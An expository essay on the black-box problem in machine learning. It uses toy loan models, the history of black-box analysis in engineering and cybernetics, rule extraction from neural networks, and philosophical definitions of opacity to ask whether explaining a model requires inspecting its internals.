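# The black-box problem in machine learning, and whether understanding a model requires opening it

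## The question and the terms it needs

A black box is a system that people know only through its inputs and outputs, because they have no access to its insides, find them too complex to follow, or choose to ignore them. Machine-learning models, which now help to assess loans, predict illness and write text, are often called black boxes. For example, a bank clerk enters a customer's income, debt and address into a program, and it returns a refusal. The clerk cannot explain what led to the refusal, and the engineers who built the program may not be able to either.

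The customer could ask what happened inside the program to produce the refusal. She could ask whether the refusal was right, meaning whether the bank has good grounds to believe she would fail to repay. Or she could ask what would have changed the answer, such as a higher income, a smaller debt or perhaps a different address. People call answers to all three questions "explanations", and they do not always notice when they move from one question to another. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, remarks that in machine learning the word often corresponds to justification, as when someone explains how a model operates in order to justify a decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use it for answers to the third question. Their example tells an applicant that the bank refused her a loan because her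 income was £30,000, and that it would have made the loan if her income had been £45,000. They observe that most earlier literature took an explanation to be an attempt to convey the internal state or logic of an algorithm, whereas theirs describes how the decision depends on facts outside the algorithm.

Researchers disagree about what counts as explaining a model's output. Some hold that an explanation must identify the mechanism that produced the output, which requires opening the model, that is, inspecting its internal states and intervening on them. Others think the explanation that matters is a justification, meaning the grounds for believing or acting on the output, whatever caused it. A third proposal is the counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have had to differ for the output to be different.

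### Models, parameters and training

In machine learning, a model is a procedure that turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called parameters. A simple loan model might subtract 2 times an applicant's debt from their income, both in thousands, and approve the loan if the result is at least 20. The 2 and the 20 are parameters. Training sets these parameters from examples. A developer starts with arbitrary values and runs the model on past customers whose repayment records the bank holds. A learning algorithm then adjusts the values where the model's answers are wrong. Suppose the model began by subtracting the debt only once. An applicant earning 50 and owing 20 would score 30 and get the loan. If the records show that customers with similar figures tended to default, the algorithm raises the weight on debt.

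In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) points out that developers choose the general type of model, the learning algorithm and the data, but normally not the final parameter values. To that extent, they do not determine how the program solves its problem. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that the parameters usually stay fixed after training, while people use the model. It counts the parameters as part of the model and users' prompts as inputs to it.

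Most of the models in dispute are neural networks, which consist of many simple connected units arranged in layers and called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a weight as the strength of one connection, and describes training as the adjustment of these strengths when the model makes mistakes. Weights make up most of a network's parameters. When an input arrives, each unit combines the numbers that reach it through its weighted connections and passes on a new number, called its internal activation. The weights are the same for every applicant, but the activations vary. In the simple loan model, the closest thing to an activation is the 40 that the program gets by doubling a debt of 20 before it reaches a decision.

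A language model is a neural network trained on very large quantities of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. The model is only part of the product that most people use. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

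Someone can have a model's parameters without knowing what they do. In a neural network, the parameters are a long list of numbers, billions of them in a large language model, and a reader of the list sees no rule about income and debt. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, the complete weights of small networks as plain text and asked which dataset each network had learned from. Claude had no tools and could not run the networks. Its answers recovered real structure, but they also filled gaps with familiar templates, in one case imposing a geometric frog on a patch of forest in a satellite image.

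### Three boxes

Real loan models have too many parts to serve as examples, so this section uses three very small imaginary ones. Each takes an income and a debt, both in whole thousands from 0 to 200, and one of 100 postcodes, so there are 201 × 201 × 100 = 4,040,100 possible applications.

Box A is the simple model already described. It approves an application when

income − 2 × debt ≥ 20

and it makes no use of the postcode.

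Box B applies the same rule, except that it refuses everyone from one postcode. Before using the program, the bank tested it on 1,000 applications from past customers. None came from that postcode, because the bank had never had a customer there.

Box C holds a table with 4,040,100 rows, one for each possible application, and each row lists the answer Box A would give. When an application comes in, the program finds its row and prints the answer without doing any arithmetic.

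Now take an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 20, who lives outside the postcode that Box B excludes. Her score is 50 − 40 = 10, which is 10 short, and all three boxes decline her. The boxes come apart on other applications:

| Application | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 50, debt 20, any other postcode | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| Income 60, debt 20, any other postcode | Approves | Approves | Approves |
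| Income 60, debt 20, the postcode missing from the tests | Approves | Declines | Approves |

A model's function is the pairing of every possible input with an output. Boxes A and B agree on all 1,000 tests but have different functions. Of the 40,401 possible applications from the excluded postcode, Box A would approve 8,281 and Box B none. A bank that bought Box B believing it was Box A would have a perfect test record supporting that belief, and might discover the mistake only when a customer with a good income and no debt applied from the excluded postcode. Engineers were studying the general limits on what anyone can infer from inputs and outputs long before machine learning.

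Boxes A and C have the same function, so testing them on all 4,040,100 applications would reveal no disagreement. They differ in mechanism, the internal parts and steps by which a model computes its function. This difference still matters to anyone who maintains the program. If the bank raises the pass mark from 20 to 25, an engineer changes one number in Box A but must correct 44,900 rows in Box C. If the bank starts to accept applicants with incomes above 200, Box A's formula still gives an answer, but Box C has no row for them.

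Box B contains all of Box A's rule plus one extra line. An engineer who opened Box B, found the subtraction and stopped there would describe most of the mechanism correctly but get the function wrong.

Sullivan illustrates the distinction between function and mechanism with a familiar example from programming, the factorial. The factorial of 7 is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 5,040. One program computes it recursively, setting up the chain of multiplications down to 1 and carrying them out only on the way back. Another computes it iteratively, keeping a running product. A scientist whose climate model needs factorials can ignore which method the computer uses, provided the answers are right, but someone who wanted to track the state of the calculation at every point would have reason to choose the iterative one. The comparison with a trained network is imperfect because nobody can state the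 function of a network that recognises photographs in a sentence, as anyone can for the factorial. A complete table of the network's answers, on the pattern of Box C, is also impossible in practice, since even black-and-white images of 28 by 28 dots come in about 10²³⁶ varieties.

A trained network may also use a mechanism that no person designed. Zednik, who separates questions about what a program does from questions about how it does it, discusses a study by Hupkes and colleagues of networks that work out sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). There are at least two ways to do this. One evaluates the innermost bracket first, giving 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1. The other works from left to right, flipping signs as it removes the brackets: 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1. Both methods give the same final answer, so the answer does not show which one a network uses, but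 their intermediate results differ. Just after processing the 3, a network using the bracket method should be carrying −1, and one using the left-to-right method should be carrying 6. Hupkes and colleagues trained secondary networks to read such values from the internal activations and found a closer match to the left-to-right method.

Philosophers asked whether a difference in mechanism matters when the function is the same long before language models existed. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a machine that is an earlier version of Box C. English has a finite number of words, so people could type only a finite, if enormous, number of different conversations in an hour. Suppose a team of programmers lists all those in which one party's replies are sensible. The machine searches the list for conversations that begin with what the two parties have typed so far, picks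 one at random, and types its next sentence. It can reply sensibly to anything, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since a programmer thought of every clever remark it produces. He takes this to prove that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this, arguing that the nature of the machine's processes is not what counts against it, and looks to its linguistic behaviour instead. Block's argument is about intelligence, which a loan program can be useful without, so it does not carry over directly to explanation. But his construction does carry over, because it gives us two systems that match on every possible input and share almost nothing inside.

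If the bank runs Box A, it declined the applicant by doing a subtraction and comparing the result with 20. If it runs Box C, it did so by searching a table. In either case, an income of 60 or a debt of 15 would have been enough for approval. If the bank had been running Box B and she had lived in the excluded postcode, no income would have been enough, and it would have been false to tell her that she needed to earn 10 more.

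Whether the refusal was right is a harder question, because nothing in any of the boxes settles it. The number 20 may be a good or a poor dividing line between people who repay and people who default. To find out, someone has to check whether borrowers who scored 10 repaid their loans. The bank may also owe her a reason that would stand up to a complaint. If Box B rejects a customer because of her postcode, an accurate account of the mechanism would be the evidence that the refusal was wrong.

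### Understanding a model and understanding the world

A person can understand a model thoroughly and learn little from it about anything else. Sullivan illustrates this with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which at first ran on a checkerboard with two kinds of coin. Each coin stands for a household. If more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest free square, and the moves continue until no coin needs to move. The board ends up segregated, although the rule requires only 30 per cent of neighbours to be alike. Anyone can follow every step, but that doesn't show that real neighbourhoods became segregated in the same way. Evidence on that point came only many years later, and it was limited. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to represent "link uncertainty".

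Sullivan also concludes that scientists can use a model whose workings they do not understand to understand something in the world, provided that the link is good. On this account, opacity is not the main obstacle. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, replies that Sullivan overstates the part that machine-learning models play in explanation. Jensen argues that such models are already well grounded in data, but that scientists lack knowledge of the causal mechanisms behind the dependencies a model has picked up. These mechanisms are out in the world, among patients or borrowers, and are not the steps inside the model. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) is similarly cautious, holding that without additional assumptions, inferences from these models reveal only associations.

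The loan example shows why the two kinds of understanding need to be kept separate. Suppose that engineers opened a large trained network and found that it computed exactly what Box A computes. They would understand the model but still not know whether debt causes people to default, or whether something else, such as losing a job, tends to cause both. An economist would want to know that, but the applicant, the bank's engineers and a regulator are asking mainly about the program that turned her down.

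The dispute over black boxes is mostly about that program. The question is whether someone who wants to understand why a model gives the outputs it gives must open it and find the mechanism, or whether they can understand it well enough from its inputs and outputs, evidence that its answers are reliable, and knowledge of what would have changed them.

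## Where the black-box idea came from

Engineers worked with black boxes for decades before anyone complained about them. Circuit designers saved a lot of work by describing a device only by its inputs and outputs, and omitting the internal workings rarely mattered. People began complaining with the arrival of learning systems, whose makers could read every number inside and still not explain the outputs.

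### Circuits and wartime equipment

An electrical engineer who connects two circuits often needs to know only what happens at the terminals, where the wires meet. In 1921 Franz Breisig described circuits with two input terminals and two output terminals using only the equations that relate their voltages. If such a circuit consists of resistors, at most four measured numbers are enough to predict the voltage on each side from the currents, however the resistors are arranged. Between 1926 and 1941 Wilhelm Cauer took the same external approach to designing circuits. He started with the relation he wanted between input and output and looked for a circuit that would produce it. Both men left out the insides because their equations held whatever the insides were, not because the insides were secret. Later writers called this black-box analysis.

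The phrase "black box" first referred to actual boxes. The Wordorigins.org entry *black box* (2020) quotes a 1932 article about the USS Utah, an old battleship that the US Navy had turned into a remote-controlled target. An operator on a destroyer steered it by pressing keys on "a little black box". In 1943 a newspaper used the same words for the automatic gun sight on American bombers. Crews relied on such equipment without understanding it, because it was both complicated and secret. The historian Peter Galison traces the term's popularity to the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where wartime radar engineers kept amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled cases.

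Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, was meanwhile trying to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Gunners could not know what the pilot intended, so Wiener instead made statistical predictions from the path the aircraft had already flown. He came to treat the pilot as a servo-mechanism, a device that corrects its own course. In a letter of June 1942, he placed this work within communication engineering, where, he wrote, people specify what an instrument does between four terminals before considering what is in the box.

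Some people used the black-box method even when they could have looked inside. In 1949 two engineers, Ryder and Kircher, wrote about the transistor in the technical journal of the Bell System, whose laboratories had invented it. *black box* quotes them as saying that nobody needs the physics of the transistor to use one in a circuit, since any black box with the same electrical behaviour at its terminals would act in the same way. They proposed to treat it as a black box and measure it from outside. The advantage for a circuit designer was being able to ignore the physics, though a physicist at Bell would have wanted to know more.

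*Building the Black Box* (Petrick, 2020) recounts how the idea passed in the 1950s and 1960s from electronic engineers to cyberneticians, who studied control and communication in animals and machines. They applied it to things that nobody had designed, including the brain. The psychologist Edwin Boring had already described the brain in a 1944 letter to Wiener as "a mysterious box with binding posts and knobs on it". Neurologists had no circuit diagram to look up, as Bell engineers did, so they had to ask how much anyone could learn about the brain from the outside.

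### Ashby's sealed device

Ashby (1956) devotes a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* to the black-box problem. He was a psychiatrist who hoped cybernetics would lead to better treatments for patients whose illnesses he could observe only from outside. In the chapter, an engineer receives a sealed box with terminals for input and output. He may apply any voltages or shocks to the input and must deduce what he can about the contents. Engineers sometimes faced this problem in practice. When a secret, sealed bomb-sight broke down, someone had to decide without opening it whether to send it for repair or scrap it. Ashby wanted to keep the casing on for a while, though most experimenters considered it a nuisance that delayed the answer. He wanted to find out which properties of the contents an experimenter could discover from outside and which he never could.

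Ashby imagined a device that had just fallen from a flying saucer, so that the experimenter would have no prior knowledge of it. The experimenter first decides which actions to count as inputs and which effects to count as outputs, because any real object offers an unlimited number of both. He then acts on the device and keeps a timed record, which Ashby called a protocol. For example, at 11.18 he does nothing and the box hums steadily at 240 cycles a second. At 11.19 he pushes over a switch marked K and the note rises to 480. At 11.20 he accidentally presses a button marked "!" and the box's temperature rises by 20°C. This stage takes no skill, because an experimenter who knows nothing about the box has no reason to prefer one test to another and may as well choose by throwing dice.

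The next job is to look for regularities. Ashby gave a bare example with two input settings, α and β, and four possible output readings, f, g, h and j. The protocol has 17 entries, and so 16 steps from one reading to the next. Sorting the steps by the input and reading that came before them gives this table:

| Reading now | Next reading, input at α | Next reading, input at β |
|---|---|---|
| f | f (3 times) | h (3 times) |
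| g | j (once) | Never tried |
| h | j (3 times) | h (twice) |
| j | f (twice) | f (twice) |

No cell in the table contains two different letters, so throughout the record the present input and reading were enough to determine the next reading. The experimenter can therefore use the table to make predictions. For example, if the dial is at f and he sets the input to β, the dial should move to h. If some cells had contained more than one letter, he could have added variables to his list, as a chemist does when a reaction becomes predictable only after he accounts for traces of chloride, or he could have settled for predicting averages.

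One cell is empty, and he may never be able to fill it, because the reading g occurs only at the start and no entry in the table leads back to it. Ashby called such states inaccessible. One of his examples was a new type of enemy mine that explodes while somebody is investigating it. Similarly, a rat that has learned a maze cannot be returned to the state it was in before, so the psychologist uses another rat. Researchers testing a trained machine-learning model can usually restart or copy it, but they cannot try every input. A bank's 1,000 test applications are a protocol in Ashby's sense, and the postcode that Box B excluded was a cell that nobody had tried.

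Ashby concluded that once an experimenter has chosen the inputs and outputs, he can learn about a black box only by rearranging its protocol, a process Ashby called recoding. The table above is one such recoding. It makes the regularities visible and supports predictions if they continue to hold, but it adds no information to the list of 17 entries.

He then made a much larger claim, that real objects "are in fact all Black Boxes". On this view, even a bicycle is a black box. We can see every link between the pedals and the wheel, but we can't see the forces between atoms that hold the metal together, and a child learns to ride knowing only that pressing on the pedals makes the wheels go round. If this is right, everyone deals with black boxes all the time, and being one is not a defect peculiar to some objects.

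Opening things is still useful despite this claim, as Ashby himself explained. An observer who has a complete table for each of several boxes, and knows how they connect, can predict the behaviour of the whole without further tests. Someone who takes the bicycle apart still has black boxes, but they are smaller and he now knows how they fit together. Unlike the child, he can work out what would happen if the chain were half as long.

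What an observer can't see also affects what he believes about the object. Ashby imagined two people watching a machine with an input and two parts. One part behaves in a certain way only when the input is at α and the other part is in state y. The other part enters state y only if the input was at another setting, μ, one step earlier. The first observer can see both parts and reports that the behaviour depends entirely on the machine's present state. The second observer cannot see the part that reaches y. He can still predict the behaviour perfectly by remembering whether the input was at μ one step earlier, so he reports that the machine has a memory. Ashby declined to take sides because the two observers are describing different systems, only one of which includes the hidden part.

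He also knew that his method would take too much work for large systems, and thought the remedy was to choose the question carefully. A beginner who asks what a cluster of 20,000 stars will do probably wants to know whether it will contract into a ball or spread out into a disc. He would not want the full answer, which would fill many volumes with numerical tables.

### White boxes, and three problems

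Wiener (1948) supplied the opposite term, "white box", in a preface he added to the second edition of *Cybernetics* in 1961. He defined a black box as a piece of apparatus that performs a definite operation on its input, though we may know nothing about the structure that performs it. A white box is a similar apparatus built to a definite plan to produce a chosen relation between input and output. He admitted that usage of both terms was "not very well determined".

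Wiener needed white boxes to imitate a black box. His method was to feed the same random electrical noise into the black box and a set of white boxes, each of which turned the noise into a different known signal. He then multiplied the black box's output by each white box's output and averaged the product. Each average shows how much of that white box's signal is in the black box's output, provided the white boxes' signals are of standard size and unrelated to one another.

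A small case shows why this works. Suppose that two white boxes each put out +1 or −1 at random, independently of each other, and that the black box, unknown to the engineer, puts out 3 times the first signal plus 2 times the second. There are four equally likely combinations:

| First white box | Second white box | Black box | Black × first | Black × second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
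| +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| | | Average | 3 | 2 |

The averages recover the 3 and the 2 without anyone opening the black box. Wiener added that feedback devices could make each white box adjust itself to the right level. The combination would then become equivalent to the black box, "even though its internal structure may be vastly different".

People now do something similar when they train a simple model to copy a complicated one, and Wiener's qualification still applies. The engineer knows how the copy works because he chose its parts. He has learned what the original does, at least on the kind of noise he used, but he has no evidence that it contains anything like a 3 and a 2.

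In 1963, the philosopher of science Mario Bunge generalised the theory in *A General Black Box Theory*. He defined the approach as treating the constitution and structure of the box as "altogether irrelevant", and he distinguished three problems. The prediction problem is to find the output from the system's properties and the input. The inverse prediction problem is to find the input from the properties and the output. The explanation problem is to work out, from only the inputs and outputs, what kind of system could have produced those outputs.

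These problems get harder in that order. If a device squares whatever number it receives, an input of 3 must give 9, so prediction has one answer. An output of 9 could have come from 3 or from −3. And someone who knows only that the device has turned 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 4 and 9 cannot be sure that it squares numbers at all. The formula

x² + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

gives the same three results, but turns 4 into 22 instead of 16. An engineer who owns the plans faces the first problem. Anyone who wants to explain a black box from its record faces the third, and more data will remove some of the candidates but not all of them.

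### What tests from outside cannot settle

Philosophers call it underdetermination when the evidence fits more than one function or more than one mechanism. Ashby took his example of evidence that fits more than one mechanism from Claude Shannon, who had shown that any given behaviour can be produced by an indefinitely large number of electrical networks. For example, a network that must conduct only when two relays, X and Y, are both on can have a contact worked by X and a contact worked by Y in a single line. Adding a second contact worked by X to that line changes the network but not its behaviour, and an engineer could go on adding contacts this way indefinitely.

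Ashby compared a machine made of a spring, a heavy wheel and a trough of liquid with another made of electrical components. With suitable values for the components, the two give identical outputs for any sequence of inputs. If someone covered their middles, no number of tests, even an infinite one, could tell them apart. Ashby presented this equivalence mainly as an advantage, because it lets an engineer who wants to know how the wheel will move build the circuit and read the answer from a meter, which is how an analogue computer works.

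In the same year Edward Moore published *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, which dealt with machines that have a finite number of internal states. According to Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996), in *Deterministic Automata*, he was the first to study what an experimenter can conclude about the internal condition of such a machine from its inputs and outputs. Each state gives out a fixed output, and each input moves the machine to another state or leaves it where it is. Here is a device of this kind, with two buttons, x and y, and one lamp:

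| State | Lamp | After pressing x | After pressing y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Goes to 4 | Goes to 3 |
| 2 | Off | Goes to 1 | Goes to 3 |
| 3 | Off | Goes to 4 | Goes to 4 |
| 4 | On | Goes to 2 | Goes to 2 |

Suppose an experimenter has this whole table and wants to know only which state the device is in. The lamp is off, so the device must be in state 1, 2 or 3. If he presses x and the lamp comes on, the device was in state 1 or state 3. Both of those lead to state 4, so no later test can show which it was. If he presses y first instead and the lamp stays off, the device was in state 1 or state 2, and both of those lead to state 3. For any two of these states, some test would tell them apart. But if the device starts in state 1, he can never be sure that it did, because whichever button he presses first destroys the evidence that the other would have revealed.

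This result led some physicists to use such machines as a model of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. It does not hold for every machine. Calude and colleagues describe a three-state machine in which one sequence of three inputs produces a different sequence of outputs from each starting state. The result also fails if the experimenter has two devices in the same state, since he can press x on one and y on the other. People studying trained models can copy them, so the result is not much of an obstacle to their work.

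Moore proved another theorem that is harder to escape. Whatever finite experiment someone performs on a machine, there are other machines, with different behaviour, that would have given the same results. To see why, take a sealed device with one button and one lamp. An experimenter presses the button three times and the lamp stays off. At least three devices fit the record:

| Device | At the start | 1 press | 2 presses | 3 presses | 4 presses |
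|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: one state, lamp off | Off | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| Q: two states, lamp off in both, and pressing never moves it from one to the other | Off | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| R: five states in a row, lamp on only in the last | Off | Off | Off | Off | On |

Devices P and Q, from an example by Calude and colleagues, have different insides but will always behave the same way, while device R will behave differently from them at the next press. A longer experiment rules out R but not all similar devices, because after any number of presses, n, somebody can describe a device with n + 2 states whose lamp comes on at press n + 1.

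A fact about the inside of the device would help. Suppose the manufacturer guarantees that it has no more than four states. If the lamp then stays off through three presses, the experimenter can be sure it will never come on, because the device has either been through all four states or returned to an earlier one and must keep repeating itself. The experimenter could not have got this guarantee from the record. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Automata, experiments with* states that no algorithm can identify every machine of a closely related type when the number of its states is unknown, although a large share of them can be identified in practice.

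Engineers still used the method despite these limits. They generally wanted to know whether a bomb-sight was worth repairing, and they could find out with a well-chosen set of tests. The limits matter more to someone who wants to rule out a rare behaviour, like Box B's treatment of one postcode, or to establish how a machine works.

### Networks that nobody could explain

Early learning machines did not yet draw the complaint. Wiener described Arthur Samuel's program at IBM, which played draughts by adding up considerations such as the number of pieces on each side and their mobility. From time to time the program recalculated the weight of each consideration from the games it had won and lost. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, it could beat Samuel. Unlike the units inside a neural network, the considerations had labels because a person had chosen them, so a heavy weight on mobility meant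 that mobility mattered.

Michael McCloskey, a cognitive psychologist, turned this into an objection in *Networks and Theories* (1991). His main example was a network built by Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland that had learned to pronounce nearly 2,900 one-syllable English words. It reproduced several findings about human readers, including their difficulty with words that are both rare and irregularly spelled. McCloskey did not dispute its performance, but he argued that it was neither a theory of how people read nor a simulation of one. A theory, he argued, has to identify what a reader knows and how the reader uses that knowledge, and Seidenberg and McClelland could not do this even for their network. Its knowledge was spread over a great many connections, and general remarks about learning and distributed knowledge did not explain why it pronounced a particular word as it did.

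He thought that networks could still be useful, as laboratory animals are. A researcher can study a rat's memory to learn about human memory, and can run experiments on the rat that would be unethical on a person, but the rat is not itself a theory of memory. Seidenberg replied in 1993 that the explanation lay in general principles of learning and representation, which the simulation tested. The two disagreed about how specific an explanation has to be.

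In the McCloskey case, unlike all the earlier ones, the modellers could already see inside the box. They had chosen the architecture and could print out every weight, but they couldn't explain what the weights did. For a scientist trying to explain human reading, that was a defect. Engineers had a similar worry, because users of the expert systems of the time could ask to see the rules behind a conclusion, while a network had no such rules for them to inspect.

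Several groups therefore tried to extract rules from networks that they had already trained. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik worked from the weights. They looked for groups of connections with similar strengths, because a unit that gives several inputs nearly equal weight is in effect counting them. Imagine a unit that switches on when its total reaches 5 and that receives four yes-or-no facts about a borrower:

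| Fact | Weight |
|---|---|
| Has a job | 2.1 |
| Owns a home | 1.9 |
| Has savings | 2.0 |
| Repaid an earlier loan | 2.0 |

Any two of these add up to at most 4.1, and any three to at least 5.9, so the unit switches on exactly when three or more of the facts are true. A person can use that rule without seeing the weights. Real networks are rarely this tidy, and the method works best when the trained weights fall into clear groups. Towell and Shavlik encouraged this by starting with networks built from approximate rules.

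Mark Craven and Shavlik took another route in 1996 with a program called Trepan. It fed inputs to the network and used the outputs to grow a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a prediction. Trepan did not need the network's weights and would have worked equally well on another kind of model. A 1995 survey by Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle had called methods like the first decompositional and methods like Trepan pedagogical. Only decompositional methods open the model. Pedagogical methods do roughly what Wiener did with his white boxes, and the tree they produce may arrive at its predictions by quite different steps from the network.

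José Benítez, Juan Luis Castro and Ignacio Requena went further than either in *Are Artificial Neural Networks Black Boxes?* (1997). They took it as a major criticism of networks that nobody had explained their behaviour satisfactorily, and argued that the criticism no longer held, because a common type of network is mathematically equal to a set of fuzzy rules. A fuzzy rule has a condition that can be true to a degree between 0 and 1, as "income is high" might be. The difficulty was to find a way of combining conditions that matched what the network does. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve, and neither "and" nor "or" behaves like that. They defined a new operation for the purpose. For the usual curve, it combines two degrees of truth, a and b, into

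ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

Two conditions that are each true to degree 0.8 give 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, so they reinforce each other. Degrees of 0.8 and 0.2 cancel out, giving 0.5.

The translation is exact, unlike Trepan's. It keeps everything in the network, so a network with 200 internal units becomes a set of at least 200 rules, each with conditions on every input. It is doubtful that someone reading those rules would understand the network any better than someone reading the weights. The proof does show that a model expressed as rules isn't necessarily easy to follow.

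### Nature as the box

Statisticians could still use the phrase to mean something else. Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) begins by describing nature as a black box. Input variables, such as a patient's age and blood tests, go in on one side, and a response, such as whether the patient survives, comes out on the other. Statisticians want to use the data to predict future responses or to learn how nature connects them to the inputs.

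Breiman distinguished two approaches to this. The data modelling culture, to which he assigned about 98 per cent of statisticians, assumes that a fairly simple formula with random variation describes what happens in the box. It estimates the numbers in the formula and draws conclusions about nature from them. The algorithmic modelling culture treats the inside of the box as complex and unknown. Its members look for any procedure that predicts the responses well, and judge it by its accuracy on cases that were not used to build it. Breiman belonged to the second group, and thought the first had drawn many questionable conclusions from formulas that fitted nature badly.

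One of his arguments concerned underdetermination. Suppose a statistician has 30 variables and wants the best formula that uses five of them. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and several of the resulting formulas may fit the data almost equally well but differ considerably on which variables matter. A formula that anyone can read gives its reader confidence in one account of which variables matter, even though the data may not favor that account over the others.

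Breiman's preferred predictors were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. He gave them an A+ for prediction and an F for ease of interpretation, whereas a single tree got a B for prediction and an A+ for interpretation. He did not think the F ruled them out. In his view, a doctor wants reliable information about which variables matter, and a more accurate model can provide that even if its workings are hard to follow. In a published comment, the statistician Bradley Efron said that at first glance the paper looked like an argument for black boxes with lots of knobs. Efron was already using the term for the algorithm, whereas Breiman had used it for nature. Nobody is to blame for nature's workings being hidden, but people can reasonably ask whoever decided to use an algorithm to justify that choice.

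### The complaint becomes a research field

The second meaning had taken over by the time deep neural networks, which have many layers, were widely used. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines black boxes as systems that hide their internal logic from the user, and calls the lack of explanation a "crucial weakness". Its reasons concern the effects on applicants, patients and defendants. In one study of 500,000 credit records, 29 per cent of consumers received scores that differed by at least 50 points between three major American credit agencies. A difference that large might cost a borrower tens of thousands of dollars over the life of a mortgage. The survey also mentions COMPAS, a score used to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. The company behind it kept its workings a trade secret. European data-protection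 law was about to give people some right to meaningful information about automated decisions, although lawyers disagreed about how much.

They sort the research into four problems, which a lender might face as follows:

| Problem | What the researcher has to produce |
|---|---|
| Model explanation | A simple model, such as a decision tree, that mimics the lender's program on all applications |
| Outcome explanation | An account of one decision, without any attempt to explain the rest |
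| Inspection | A picture or text that shows some aspect of the program's behaviour, such as how approvals change as income rises |
| Transparent box design | A readable model, trained on the original data to do the job itself |

Guidotti and colleagues distinguish between the accuracy and the fidelity of the simple models that mimic black boxes. Accuracy measures how often a model is right about the world, while fidelity measures how often it agrees with the black box. Suppose a lender's program is right about 90 borrowers out of 100, and a decision tree agrees with the program on 95 of them. The tree could be right about as few as 85 borrowers or as many as 95. If it were right about 95, it would be more accurate than the program, but its five disagreements would still count against it as an explanation of the program.

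Fidelity also depends on which cases someone tests. A tree grown from the 1,000 applications that the bank used on Box B could reach 100 per cent fidelity and contain no trace of the excluded postcode. It therefore matters a great deal whether the researcher can test the program on new cases or has only a fixed set of past decisions. Guidotti and colleagues raise this point but set it aside because they found too little research on it.

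They use the phrase "open the black box" for a solution to any of the four problems, even one that doesn't examine the program's internals. A decision tree that mimics a program is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one produced after training, and it can be built from the program's inputs and outputs alone. Their example of inspection doesn't examine the internals either, since it varies the inputs and observes how the predictions change. Transparent box design avoids the original program altogether. In Ashby's terms, most of this is recoding the protocol, and it has the limits that he and Moore described.

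They also don't think every hidden mechanism needs an explanation. They accept any black box for a task like finding cats in pictures, if mistakes have no important consequences. They add that an explanation that suits a data scientist may not suit someone with little time or no technical background. A loan applicant who asks why the program turned her down may be unable to follow a decision tree that the program's engineers find clear.

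## What makes a model opaque, and to whom

Opacity depends on the person as well as on the program. Most later definitions start from one that the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in 2009, writing mainly about computer simulations in science. He called a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that someone needs to know about. Box A, the program that approves a loan when income minus twice the debt is at least 20, is opaque to a new clerk on Monday. If a colleague tells her the rule on Tuesday, the program stops being opaque to her, although it has not changed.

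Humphreys also defined a stronger condition, essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all its relevant elements. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, interprets this as a practical rather than logical limit on how much information people can handle. Humphreys allowed for a science that computers could follow but humans could not. Zednik goes further and counts time, money and computing power among the limits, so better tools can make fewer processes essentially opaque. This is hard to reconcile with Humphreys's definition, because having more resources does not change what kind of being someone is.

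Humphreys did not say in his definition what makes an element relevant. Zednik suggests that an element is something like a step between input and output, and that it is relevant if the person knows it and can cite it to explain the output or another step. Taken literally, this would mean that nothing could be opaque, because nobody can fail to know a relevant element if only known elements are relevant. The definition works if a relevant element is one the person could cite if they knew it, which is presumably what Zednik means.

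Humphreys's definition also strictly requires the person to know all the relevant elements. Someone who knows everything about Box B except that it refuses one postcode would call it transparent by any ordinary measure, but the definition rightly classes it as opaque to them. However, it also puts a person who has missed one detail in the same class as a person who knows nothing. Greif reports an alternative that Claus Beisbart proposed in 2021, in which a process is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

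### Secrecy, skill and scale

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how a machine-learning program reaches its results. A company or government may keep the program secret, the person may lack the technical skill to read it, or the program may be so large, and combine its variables in a way so unlike human reasoning, that access and skill are not enough. A court order can overcome secrecy and a programming course can teach the skill, but neither would help with the scale of a learned system.

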